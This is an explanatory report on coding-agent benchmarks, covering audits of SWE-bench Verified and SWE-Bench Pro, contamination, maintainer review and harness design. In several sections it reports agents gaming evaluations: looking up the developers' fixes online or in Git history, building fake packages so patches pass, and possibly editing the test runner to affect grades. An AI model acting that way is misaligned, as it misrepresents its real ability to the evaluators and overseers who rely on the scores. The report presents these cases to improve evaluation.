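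Zhang and colleagues found that the same agent and model did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, and they suggest that agents had overfitted to the older benchmark. That's plausible, but the new tasks also come from different projects and no one screened them, so they may be harder or less fair. Comparing older and newer tasks from the same projects would be better evidence. Jimenez and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, separating tasks from before that year from later ones, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved at most about 5% of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about later models.

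### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A resolved task shows that the patch produced the behavior the hidden tests check for and didn't break the other tests in the same files. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out, developers write the tests in a pull request for one specific change, not as a standard for every solution. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions, which maintainers consider before merging a patch.

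For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 Verified tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5; 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them who wrote each patch.

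The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To account for variation in reviewers' decisions, METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure. After this adjustment, success rates based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than those based on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

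METR's unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches, gives about 55%, for an adjusted rejection rate of about 45%. But with only 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which puts the adjusted rejection rate between about 30% and 53%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

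Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had given false positives. Others worked but had poor code quality, which was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for the Claude models. An agent might have fixed many of these problems after a review, as human developers usually do, but METR gave each agent only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

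The review conditions also differed from normal work. The maintainers didn't have their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the AI patches to pass.

False negatives seemed to be rare. The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those tasks. With so few tasks, though, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

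The adjusted success rate based on maintainers' decisions also rose more slowly from older to newer models than the rate based on tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If that difference is real, test scores exaggerate progress as well as current ability. But the difference depends on which models METR includes. Among models that were the best available when released, it was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be chance.

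## Faulty tests, leaked answers and repaired software benchmarks

In 2026, OpenAI gave up on two software benchmarks in five months. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, and in July it withdrew that recommendation. Its audits, along with those of other groups, found tests that reject correct code, answers that an agent can look up while it works, and answers that a model has learned in training. A container that starts in the same state each time solves only part of this:

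| Fault | Usual effect on scores | How researchers detect it | Does a fixed container prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct code | Lowers them | Engineers compare the task with its tests and read rejected patches | Only when the cause is a changed software version |
| Answer available during the run | Raises them | Auditors read trajectories, or rerun the agent with the routes closed | Yes, if the container holds no later code history and has no open network |
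| Answer learned in training | Raises them | Testers ask the model to recall the fix, disguise the code or use newer tasks | No |

A fixed container can even spread a fault. If its copy of the project includes the developers' later work, every agent that runs in it has access to the answer.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The percentages imply these counts:

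- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the issue didn't mention. For a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test can run. SWE-bench's original filters should have removed this kind of task.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra behavior. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.
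- Another 7 tasks had other problems.

That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no agent could ever pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

An agent can score above this ceiling by guessing what an unfair test requires or by already knowing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, had tests that required a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1. If all 31 tasks are among the 82, a model that solved them and every sound task would score 89.8%.

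A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore mostly reflect memorization. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training.

The share of flawed tasks could also be higher than 16.4%, because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks accept at least one solution, but they may reject other good ones or accept bad ones. But the 59.4% doesn't represent the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose the tasks that were most likely to have problems.

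### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had written for Epoch AI that the error rate was "relatively low", between 5% and 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. About 6% of the benchmark is invalid if that rate holds for all 85 tasks. The estimate rises to 10% if the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved.

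Ten percent of the benchmark is 50 tasks, so Epoch AI's rate of 35% implies a pool of about 143 doubtful tasks, close to OpenAI's 138. The two groups therefore suspected about the same number of tasks, though not necessarily the same ones, but disagreed about how many of them were flawed. Epoch AI checked only 40 tasks, which gives its 35% a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 51%, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap to OpenAI's 59.4%. Leniency isn't a good explanation either, because Brand and Denain deliberately judged the tasks strictly to get an upper bound. More likely, OpenAI's six or more engineers per task found faults that Epoch AI's smaller review missed.

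Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its own results page, although the page still quotes the old estimate of 5–10%.

Any such estimate depends partly on what counts as a flaw. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual screening in which 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose issue text or comments contained the solution. Brand and Denain don't count these as errors, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix and many projects ask them to. That's reasonable if the aim is to imitate everyday bug fixing, but such tasks show little about whether an agent can work out a solution itself.

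### Answers learned in training

To look for memorized answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task without giving them the code. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the developers' fix and let it change its questions over 15 turns. A judging model checked the clearest cases of recall to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the old and the new rule for valid usernames when given only the ID of a Django task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes after a short hint. Some of the tasks were clearly in these models' training data, but OpenAI doesn't report how many.

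In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed issues to models piece by piece and checked whether the models produced details about the task that they hadn't yet been shown. Each model did so on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled part of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%.

The 18% is the more convincing figure. The 65% also includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, and a model that knows Django well can often guess either from a bug report. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on material outside it. Memory probably explains some of the difference, but the second figure shows that a model can often name the right file without having seen the benchmark.

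Recall doesn't show how much memory raises the scores, so Chen and colleagues disguised the projects to measure the effect. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions consistently throughout the code (`QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. After changing the code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

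Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the four models. Renaming lowered them more than any other single change. The agents also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps were spent searching the code. On tasks from after the models' release, the same changes had little effect on success rates, so they don't seem to make tasks much harder in themselves.

The drop reflects ordinary familiarity with a project as well as memorized answers. Someone who had worked on Django for years would also slow down if every name in it changed. That familiarity is useful for work on Django, but a company with private code should expect agents to do worse on its code.

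Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, work out which tasks a model has probably seen, using only its text output and the public history of each project. Their method has two stages:

1. They test whether the project was in the training data. They give the model the beginning of a piece of code that recurs within the project but is rare elsewhere, and see whether it can produce the exact word that comes next. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability P₀, the chance of at least k successes in n attempts is Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With P₀ = 0.1, six successes in 20 attempts would happen only about 1% of the time, so they would be good evidence of training.
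2. They check whether the developers' fix was still in the project just before the model's training data ends. If it was, a model that trained on the project very likely saw the fix.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three older open models whose training data is public. The method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random contaminated task above a random clean one, was around 0.9. They then removed the tasks it marked as contaminated from the leaderboard results. On medium-difficulty tasks, the success rates of the top ten submissions fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems, which they take as a sign that newer models generalize better.

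They may be right, but contamination isn't the only difference between the clean tasks and the others. A task counts as clean mainly when developers later removed or rewrote the fix, and code that developers keep rewriting may be harder to repair. The groups are also small. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8% of Verified, or about 40 tasks.

Two simpler checks for memorized fixes can mislead. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares agents' passing patches with the developers' own and finds little overlap, which argues against word-for-word copying. But a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. *Cross-Context Verification* looks for models that give the same answer in separate sessions, on the theory that only reasoned answers vary. But a model could also reason its way to the same answer every time if a simple bug has one obvious fix.

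On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. OpenAI's probes had also found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less often, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Answers available during the run

An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up. Most software projects use Git, which stores every past version of the code. Some SWE-bench containers, and later some SWE-Bench Pro containers, included Git history from after the bug report, so the agent's own folder contained the developers' fix. An agent with internet access could also find the fix on GitHub.

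Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much this matters for Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. A language model read 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Most had found it on the web and the rest in the project's history. Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access:

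| Model | Open set-up | Sealed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Open access therefore makes comparisons over time especially misleading, because some of the apparent improvement from one model to the next comes from better searching. Cursor has a reason to criticize public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one, but its model had the biggest drop in the study.

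Retrieving answers raises the score by less than the share of retrieved answers suggests. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks in the open set-up and looked up the fix in about 400 of them, but it passed only about 100 fewer tasks when the container was sealed. It could apparently solve most of the 400 without looking up the fix. Dan and colleagues found something similar when they prepared the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. One model had passed 351 tasks by copying the developers' solution from GitHub, and it still passed 237 of them after they blocked the site. Each comparison uses separate runs, so some of the changes are due to chance.

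SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a 2026 revision by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, blocks a list of code-hosting sites, hides files connected with the tests and corrects 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that when the leaks were blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Those 15 give a rough idea of how many results change by chance, so most of the 186 must come from blocking the leaks.

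The usual remedy is to delete the later history, which takes little effort. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed it from their containers. Epoch AI deletes everything after the original issue and also blocks network access. But these fixes don't correct old scores, and a tester who still has the old containers may not notice that they include the later history.

### SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks

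The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Claude wrote at least some of the analysis. The audit found that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to add a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another task, from the flipt project, the developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and written tests to match, so an agent that implemented it correctly would fail.

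Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its project, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

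The true figure could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks and so didn't count faults in the other 445. It could also be lower, because they may have called some sound tasks broken. They judged 87% of the flagged tasks broken, and the review included no unflagged tasks for comparison, so there is no way to tell how often they would make that mistake.

The 30% also combines faults with opposite effects. Some tests reject good patches because they check for details the task never stated, and others accept bad patches because they check too little. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Weak tests are one reason the top score could already be 80.3% with 30% of the tasks broken.

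OpenAI retracted its recommendation and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. The Decoder reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Repairing the tasks

SWE-Bench Pro V2, by Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI, is an attempt to keep the public tasks usable. After earlier automated checks and repairs, the team looked for faulty tasks in two ways.

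In the first audit, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and the reference patch, without running any code. After a person reviewed the results, 161 tasks were still suspect. In the second audit, the team ran two strong models on every task, each in two harnesses, and a language model judged whether each failure was due to the agent or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. Some faults apparently show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution that the tests reject.

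Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks. They rejected the flags on 45, so the automated audits were not reliable on their own. When the tests checked for behavior that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions, without explaining how to implement it. They dropped tasks whose tests were themselves at fault, because loosening the tests would have changed what the benchmark measures.

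In one task, an agent has to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to keep names exactly as they were, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". After the engineers added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved the task, which none had solved before.

An engineer who has seen the developers' solution may not notice that an instruction is incomplete, because the missing detail can seem obvious. The team therefore used *blind re-implementation*, in which a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the edited text alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a person can solve the task from its description, but the tests may still reject other good solutions.

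A final pass over the whole benchmark led to many more changes. In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89:

| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or container | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
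| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Other | 15 | 6 | |

These 480 repaired tasks are 66% of the original 731 in SWE-Bench Pro, but not all of them were necessarily broken. For 223 of them, the only individual change was to the grading files. Many of their scripts, for example, had run a project's entire test suite even though only a few tests counted, and the full run could exhaust the memory or time out. Excluding those 223 tasks leaves 257, or 35% of the original set, which is close to what OpenAI's engineers found.

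### Closing the routes around a task

V2 also removes the fix from the code history and, while the agent is working, lets its container connect only to the server that runs the model. SWE-Bench Pro Verified instead uses a list of forbidden sites, so an agent could still find the answer on a site that the list omits.

With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 (5.0%) contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the project the task came from. Jain's auditor found a much higher rate for Opus 4.8, which had looked up the answer online in 57% of trajectories. A rate from one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another. The two studies used different models, and Jain notes that the rate depends on the prompt and rose when agents were told to keep working without stopping.

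The team also moved the grading to a separate container. The original program ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used, so an agent could affect its grade by changing something outside the project's code, such as an installed package or the program that runs the tests. V2 saves the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the container, and runs the tests there, so changes made elsewhere don't carry over.

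With the network closed, agents sometimes needed a package they couldn't download and made a fake one. On three tasks, Gemini's patches relied on fake packages, so they passed in the container it had worked in and failed in the clean one. Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also had passes overturned for this reason. A fake included in the patch would be carried into the clean container, so the team also scans patches for suspicious additions.

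Nothing in this protocol prevents memorization. The fixes are public and older than the models, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

### What V2's scores separate

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, resolved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks. The team also picked out 51 difficult tasks, called the Hard split. These are five of the eleven systems tested:

| System | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
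|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Every remaining task has been solved by at least one leading model, so none is impossible. On the old version, a faulty test could cause a failure, while a failure on V2 is usually worth investigating as the agent's error. But the benchmark no longer ranks the strongest systems, since Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differ by two tasks.

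The Hard split separates weaker systems better. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but on the Hard ones Astra resolves 46 and Gemini 30. The team chose Hard tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, so if Gemini was one of those families, its score is low partly because of how the tasks were chosen. The team also edited 39 of the 51 instructions after choosing the tasks, so some tasks may have been hard mainly because of their old wording.

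The newer models are better, but the tasks also changed, so scores on V2 aren't comparable with those on the original version. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs on the original version because the agent and the hidden tests had both edited the same data file, which prevented the grading program from adding the tests.

### Publishing tasks or withholding them

The audits of SWE-Bench Pro were possible because anyone can download its public tasks, but this also means that the tasks and their solutions can end up in training data. Withholding tasks reduces that risk but keeps outsiders from finding faults. No outside audit covers the benchmark's 1,134 private tasks. Scale AI's team made them in a similar way, so they may well have similar faults. Unfair tests could be one more reason why agents did worse on the startups' code.

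*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides defenses against contamination into three kinds. Developers can restrict access to some tasks, write original tasks whose solutions have never been public, or keep collecting new tasks, as *SWE-rebench* (2025) does. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* combines the first two. Engineers from Toptal, a freelance network, wrote 100 change requests for projects they knew well, along with unpublished solutions. The team released 24 of these tasks and held back 76. It also compared all 100 with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

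Since outsiders can't inspect most of the graders, the team's own checks matter more. Each grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks also have control patches, which test the grader. For 35 tasks, these include a valid alternative solution, which must pass. For 30, they include a patch that cheats, for example by disabling the feature under test, which must fail. For 42, they include a lazy attempt, which must score low.

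The valid alternatives help detect the fault that OpenAI found most often in SWE-bench Verified, because a grader that requires one function name would reject a correct solution that uses another. But 65 tasks have no valid alternatives, and the existing ones cover only solutions that someone thought of. The team plans to have an independent judge check the grading of real runs and to publish how often the judge disagrees with the grader.

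The tasks give partial credit. Each one has criteria with scores cᵢ between 0 and 1 and weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a run normally scores Σ wᵢcᵢ. If the run fails a condition that the task's author marked as essential, its score can't exceed a cap. With a cap of 0.60, for example, a run that earns 0.85 on the criteria but fails an essential condition gets 0.60. A run that breaks an absolute rule, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests, scores 0.

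Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, and the weakest of the seven models scores 32.2%. These are average marks, so they aren't comparable with SWE-bench's resolve rates. Opus 5.5 earned full marks on only 26.6% of its runs. The scores are low partly because the team selected tasks that current models found hard. The team also discarded and repeated runs that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. This favors the models, because a user would probably count such a run as a failure.

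Outsiders can check the method on the 24 public tasks, but those tasks can't establish the quality of the 76 withheld ones. Even if the team chose the public tasks at random and auditors found no fault in any, about ten of the withheld tasks could still be faulty, since a random choice would miss all ten about 5% of the time. Withheld tasks can also leak, because anyone who tests a commercial model on one has to send it to that company's servers.

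*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) divides its benchmark more evenly, with eight public products and nine private ones. It asks agents to build whole web products for Replit, a software-building platform. For tasks that are published online, OpenAI suggests safeguards such as a password or a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter a file out of training data, though this works only if every developer looks for it.

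*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which could apply to both public and private benchmarks. Whoever publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher should report a second score for those.

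A developer can publish much of this without revealing private tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues report why they rejected some submissions and how many tasks have each kind of control patch. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reports a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE but, as Ganhotra points out, gives no information about how OpenAI chose or checked the tasks.

Ganhotra also criticizes OpenAI for publishing the findings of its two audits without the verdicts on individual tasks. The tasks are already public, so withholding the verdicts protects nothing. If OpenAI listed the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, anyone with an agent's task-by-task results could recalculate its score on the other 418. A list for SWE-Bench Pro would let readers check whether OpenAI and the V2 team had found the same faults.

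## SWE-agent: how the interface changes the score

A score depends on the harness even when the tasks, tests and containers have no faults. Yang and colleagues measured this in 2024 by giving GPT-4 Turbo the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with different commands. The model solved 11% with an ordinary Linux shell and 18% with commands designed for a language model.

SWE-agent uses the term *agent-computer interface* for the commands a harness offers the model and the form in which it reports results back. Human programmers rarely work in a bare shell, since their editors mark errors and let them jump between files. The models of 2024 couldn't operate such software well because it relies on windows and menus. They also handled long output badly. A person can skip the irrelevant parts, but a model has to process all of it, which costs money and can distract it.

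### One turn

In one example, SWE-agent is repairing a file of 3,093 lines that solves equations in whole numbers. A turn goes like this:

1. The model writes a thought and a command. Here the thought is that the code should check whether all the powers are the same, and the command replaces lines 404 to 407 with new text.
2. SWE-agent checks the format of the reply. If it is wrong, SWE-agent sends an error message and asks again. Once the model gets the format right, SWE-agent deletes all of those messages except the first.
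3. SWE-agent runs the command in the task's container.
4. It sends back a short report, in this case the edited part of the file. If a command prints nothing, the report says that it ran successfully.
5. Before later turns, SWE-agent shortens old reports. The last five stay complete, and each earlier one shrinks to a single line. The model's own thoughts and commands remain.

The opening prompt explains the commands and includes a *demonstration*, the full record of a successful run on another task.

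Most successful runs began with an attempt to reproduce the bug. In 156 of the 286 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved on the full benchmark, its first three commands created a file, wrote a test script in it and ran the script. From the fifth turn on, the model mostly alternated between editing code and running it. Half of the successful runs finished within 12 turns.

### The special commands

The model can still use ordinary shell commands. SWE-agent adds three groups of its own:

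- **Search.** `find_file` looks for file names, while `search_dir` and `search_file` look for text in a folder or a file. Each prints a compact list of matches. If there are more than 50, it prints none and asks for a narrower search.
- **Viewer.** `open` shows 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. Other commands scroll or jump to a given line.
- **Editor.** `edit 404:407` replaces those lines and then shows the result. The model can copy the line numbers from the viewer and doesn't have to work them out.

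The editor checks every change to Python code with a *linter*, a program that finds mistakes in code without running it. The linter looks only for serious problems, such as bad indentation or undefined names. If an edit introduces one, SWE-agent cancels the edit and shows the model the error, the edited code, and the original code. During development, the agent repeated the same bad edit more often when the message left out the edited code.

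The check can also block a good plan. To remove a parameter from a function, the agent must first remove every use of it, or make all the changes in one edit. If it removes the parameter first, the remaining uses refer to an undefined name and the linter rejects the change.

### What each part contributed

With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark and 18.00% (54 tasks) of Lite. The best earlier result on the full benchmark was 3.8%, from a system that chose files with a text search and had Claude 3 Opus write a patch in one reply. With SWE-agent, the same model solved 10.46% of the full benchmark. All these scores are now only of historical interest.

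Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite:

| Part | Change | Success rate | Tasks lost, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | No linter | 15.0% | 9 |
| Editor | No edit command | 10.3% | 23 |
| Search | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% | 18 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% | 7 |
| Viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% | 11 |
| Viewer | Whole file at once | 12.7% | 16 |
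| Context | Old reports kept in full | 15.0% | 9 |
| Context | No demonstration | 16.3% | 5 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a shell command that is awkward for changes of several lines. Neither method shows the model the edited file. SWE-agent without its editor solved 31 tasks, two fewer than the plain shell agent, even with its search commands and viewer.

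The losses can't be added together. The largest losses for the four parts total 22 percentage points, more than the whole score. Some parts depend on each other; for example, the editor relies on the viewer's line numbers. Losses of five to nine tasks could also be due to chance, because some tasks switched between solved and unsolved when the team repeated identical runs.

The finding about search is the most surprising. The one-at-a-time version imitates search in code editors such as VSCode, where people press a key to go to the next match. Its advantage is that each match appears with the lines around it, so the agent can start editing at once. But GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match, and on a common word this used up its budget or the space in its prompt. An agent without special search commands could still use shell commands such as `grep`, which sometimes returned too much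 but printed all the matches in a single turn.

An interface can prevent only some failures. GPT-4o sorted SWE-agent's failed runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause, and its labels matched the researchers' on 87% of a test sample. It attributed 23.4% of the failures to a chain of failed edits, which better commands might prevent, and 52.0% to fixes that were wrong or too narrow, where better commands are less likely to help.

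### How much better than a shell?

Yang and colleagues describe the gain over a plain shell both as 10.7 percentage points and as a 64% relative increase. Each figure uses a different baseline, because they ran the shell agent with and without a demonstration:

| | Plain shell | SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a demonstration | 11.0% (33 tasks) | 18.0% (54 tasks) | 21 tasks |
| Without one | 7.3% (22 tasks) | 16.3% (49 tasks) | 27 tasks |

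The 64% figure comes from comparing the two agents in the first row. The 10.7-point figure comes from comparing SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell agent without one, so it includes the benefit of the demonstration. SWE-agent's lead is 7 points when both agents get a demonstration and 9 when neither does, which is still a large effect with the same model. With the demonstration, the shell agent solved 11 more tasks and SWE-agent only 5 more, which suggests that an example can make up for part of what a plain shell lacks.

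The budget affects the comparison too. When a run reached $4 in model fees, SWE-agent stopped it and submitted whatever edits existed. On the full benchmark this happened in 31% of all runs but only 7% of the successful ones, so the team doubted that more money would help much. That is reasonable for the final design but less clear for the variants in the ablation table, since showing whole files or keeping old reports makes each turn more expensive. Some of those variants may have solved fewer tasks because they reached the limit sooner.

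A dollar limit also gives a cheaper model more turns. In successful runs, a turn cost about 11 cents with GPT-4 Turbo and 17 cents with Claude 3 Opus, so $4 paid for roughly 37 turns with the first and 23 with the second.

The team designed the interface by studying runs on hand-picked development tasks, which SWE-bench keeps separate from its test tasks. They then tried different settings on 37 random development tasks, with five runs per task. GPT-4 Turbo solved 15.1% when the viewer showed 100 lines and 10.8% when it showed 200. This was a proper way to tune an agent, since it didn't expose the test tasks. But the shell agent came from an earlier project, and it might have beaten 11% with the same effort put into its prompts and output. The 7-point gain is therefore that of a tuned interface over a fairly basic shell.

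The team tuned the commands mainly for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus also did well with them, but the team didn't test it with a plain shell, so we don't know how much the commands helped it.

### mini-SWE-agent

In 2025 the same team released a harness with almost none of these features. SWE-agent's *Mini SWE Agent* describes the new design, whose core is about 100 lines of Python:

- The model can use only Bash, the usual Linux shell. It has no special commands for searching, viewing or editing.
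- Every command runs in a new process. If the model changes folder in one command, the next command starts in the original folder again. This makes the harness more stable and easy to run in any container.
- The harness adds each command and result to the end of the prompt and never shortens or removes old ones. The saved trajectory is therefore exactly what the model saw.

The 2024 ablations suggest that this design should perform poorly. In them, SWE-agent solved 23 fewer tasks without the edit command and 9 fewer when it kept old reports. The makers say this changed because models became more capable within a year and no longer needed much of the special interface.

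Later scores support them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent, a much smaller harness, by 13.6 points, according to *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it led by only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 77.6% to 76.8%, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design. Developers have also trained models heavily on agent work since 2024, so some of this change may reflect practice with shells more than general ability.

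Special commands can still help with other kinds of work. When Hu and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, it did better at building whole programs. The 2024 ablations show only what helped GPT-4 Turbo fix bugs, so a harness designer has to test the same choices again with each new model and type of task.

### One harness for many models

A harness this simple makes it easier to compare models. SWE-bench's maintainers set up a leaderboard called Bash Only, on which every model attempts the Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent. They make general fixes to the set-up but say they don't tune it for higher scores.

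Other evaluators have adopted mini-SWE-agent. The testing company Vals AI lists it as the harness for most 2026 models in its SWE-bench table, although Cursor's Composer 2.5 appears with Cursor's own tool. Epoch AI reports that every current entry for DeepSWE, a set of 113 original programming tasks, uses it. In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) used it to run 11 models on 53 tasks from SGLang, software for running language models on servers. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gives the usual reason for this choice, that differences in scores should then come mainly from the models.

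A small harness also interferes less with the environment. Dan and colleagues ran three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent and two larger harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. They had to add system packages to some older containers to install the larger two. With both, agents also used a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt part of the project with the harness's copy and the grader then crashed.

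The harness's name alone doesn't identify a set-up. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted the command from the model's written reply, while version 2 uses *tool calling*, a structured format that many models are trained to use for requesting actions. The leaderboard also set the temperature to zero for version 1 where the model allowed it, and leaves it unset for version 2. SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

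### Is a minimal harness neutral?

Even a minimal harness has to decide how long a command may run and when to stop the agent, and researchers choose different limits. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used mini-SWE-agent for tasks in which an agent extends a project through five successive requests. The paper's limits below apply to each request.

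| Study | Time per command | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 30 seconds | No limit | 50 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues | 120 seconds | 120 | 40 minutes |
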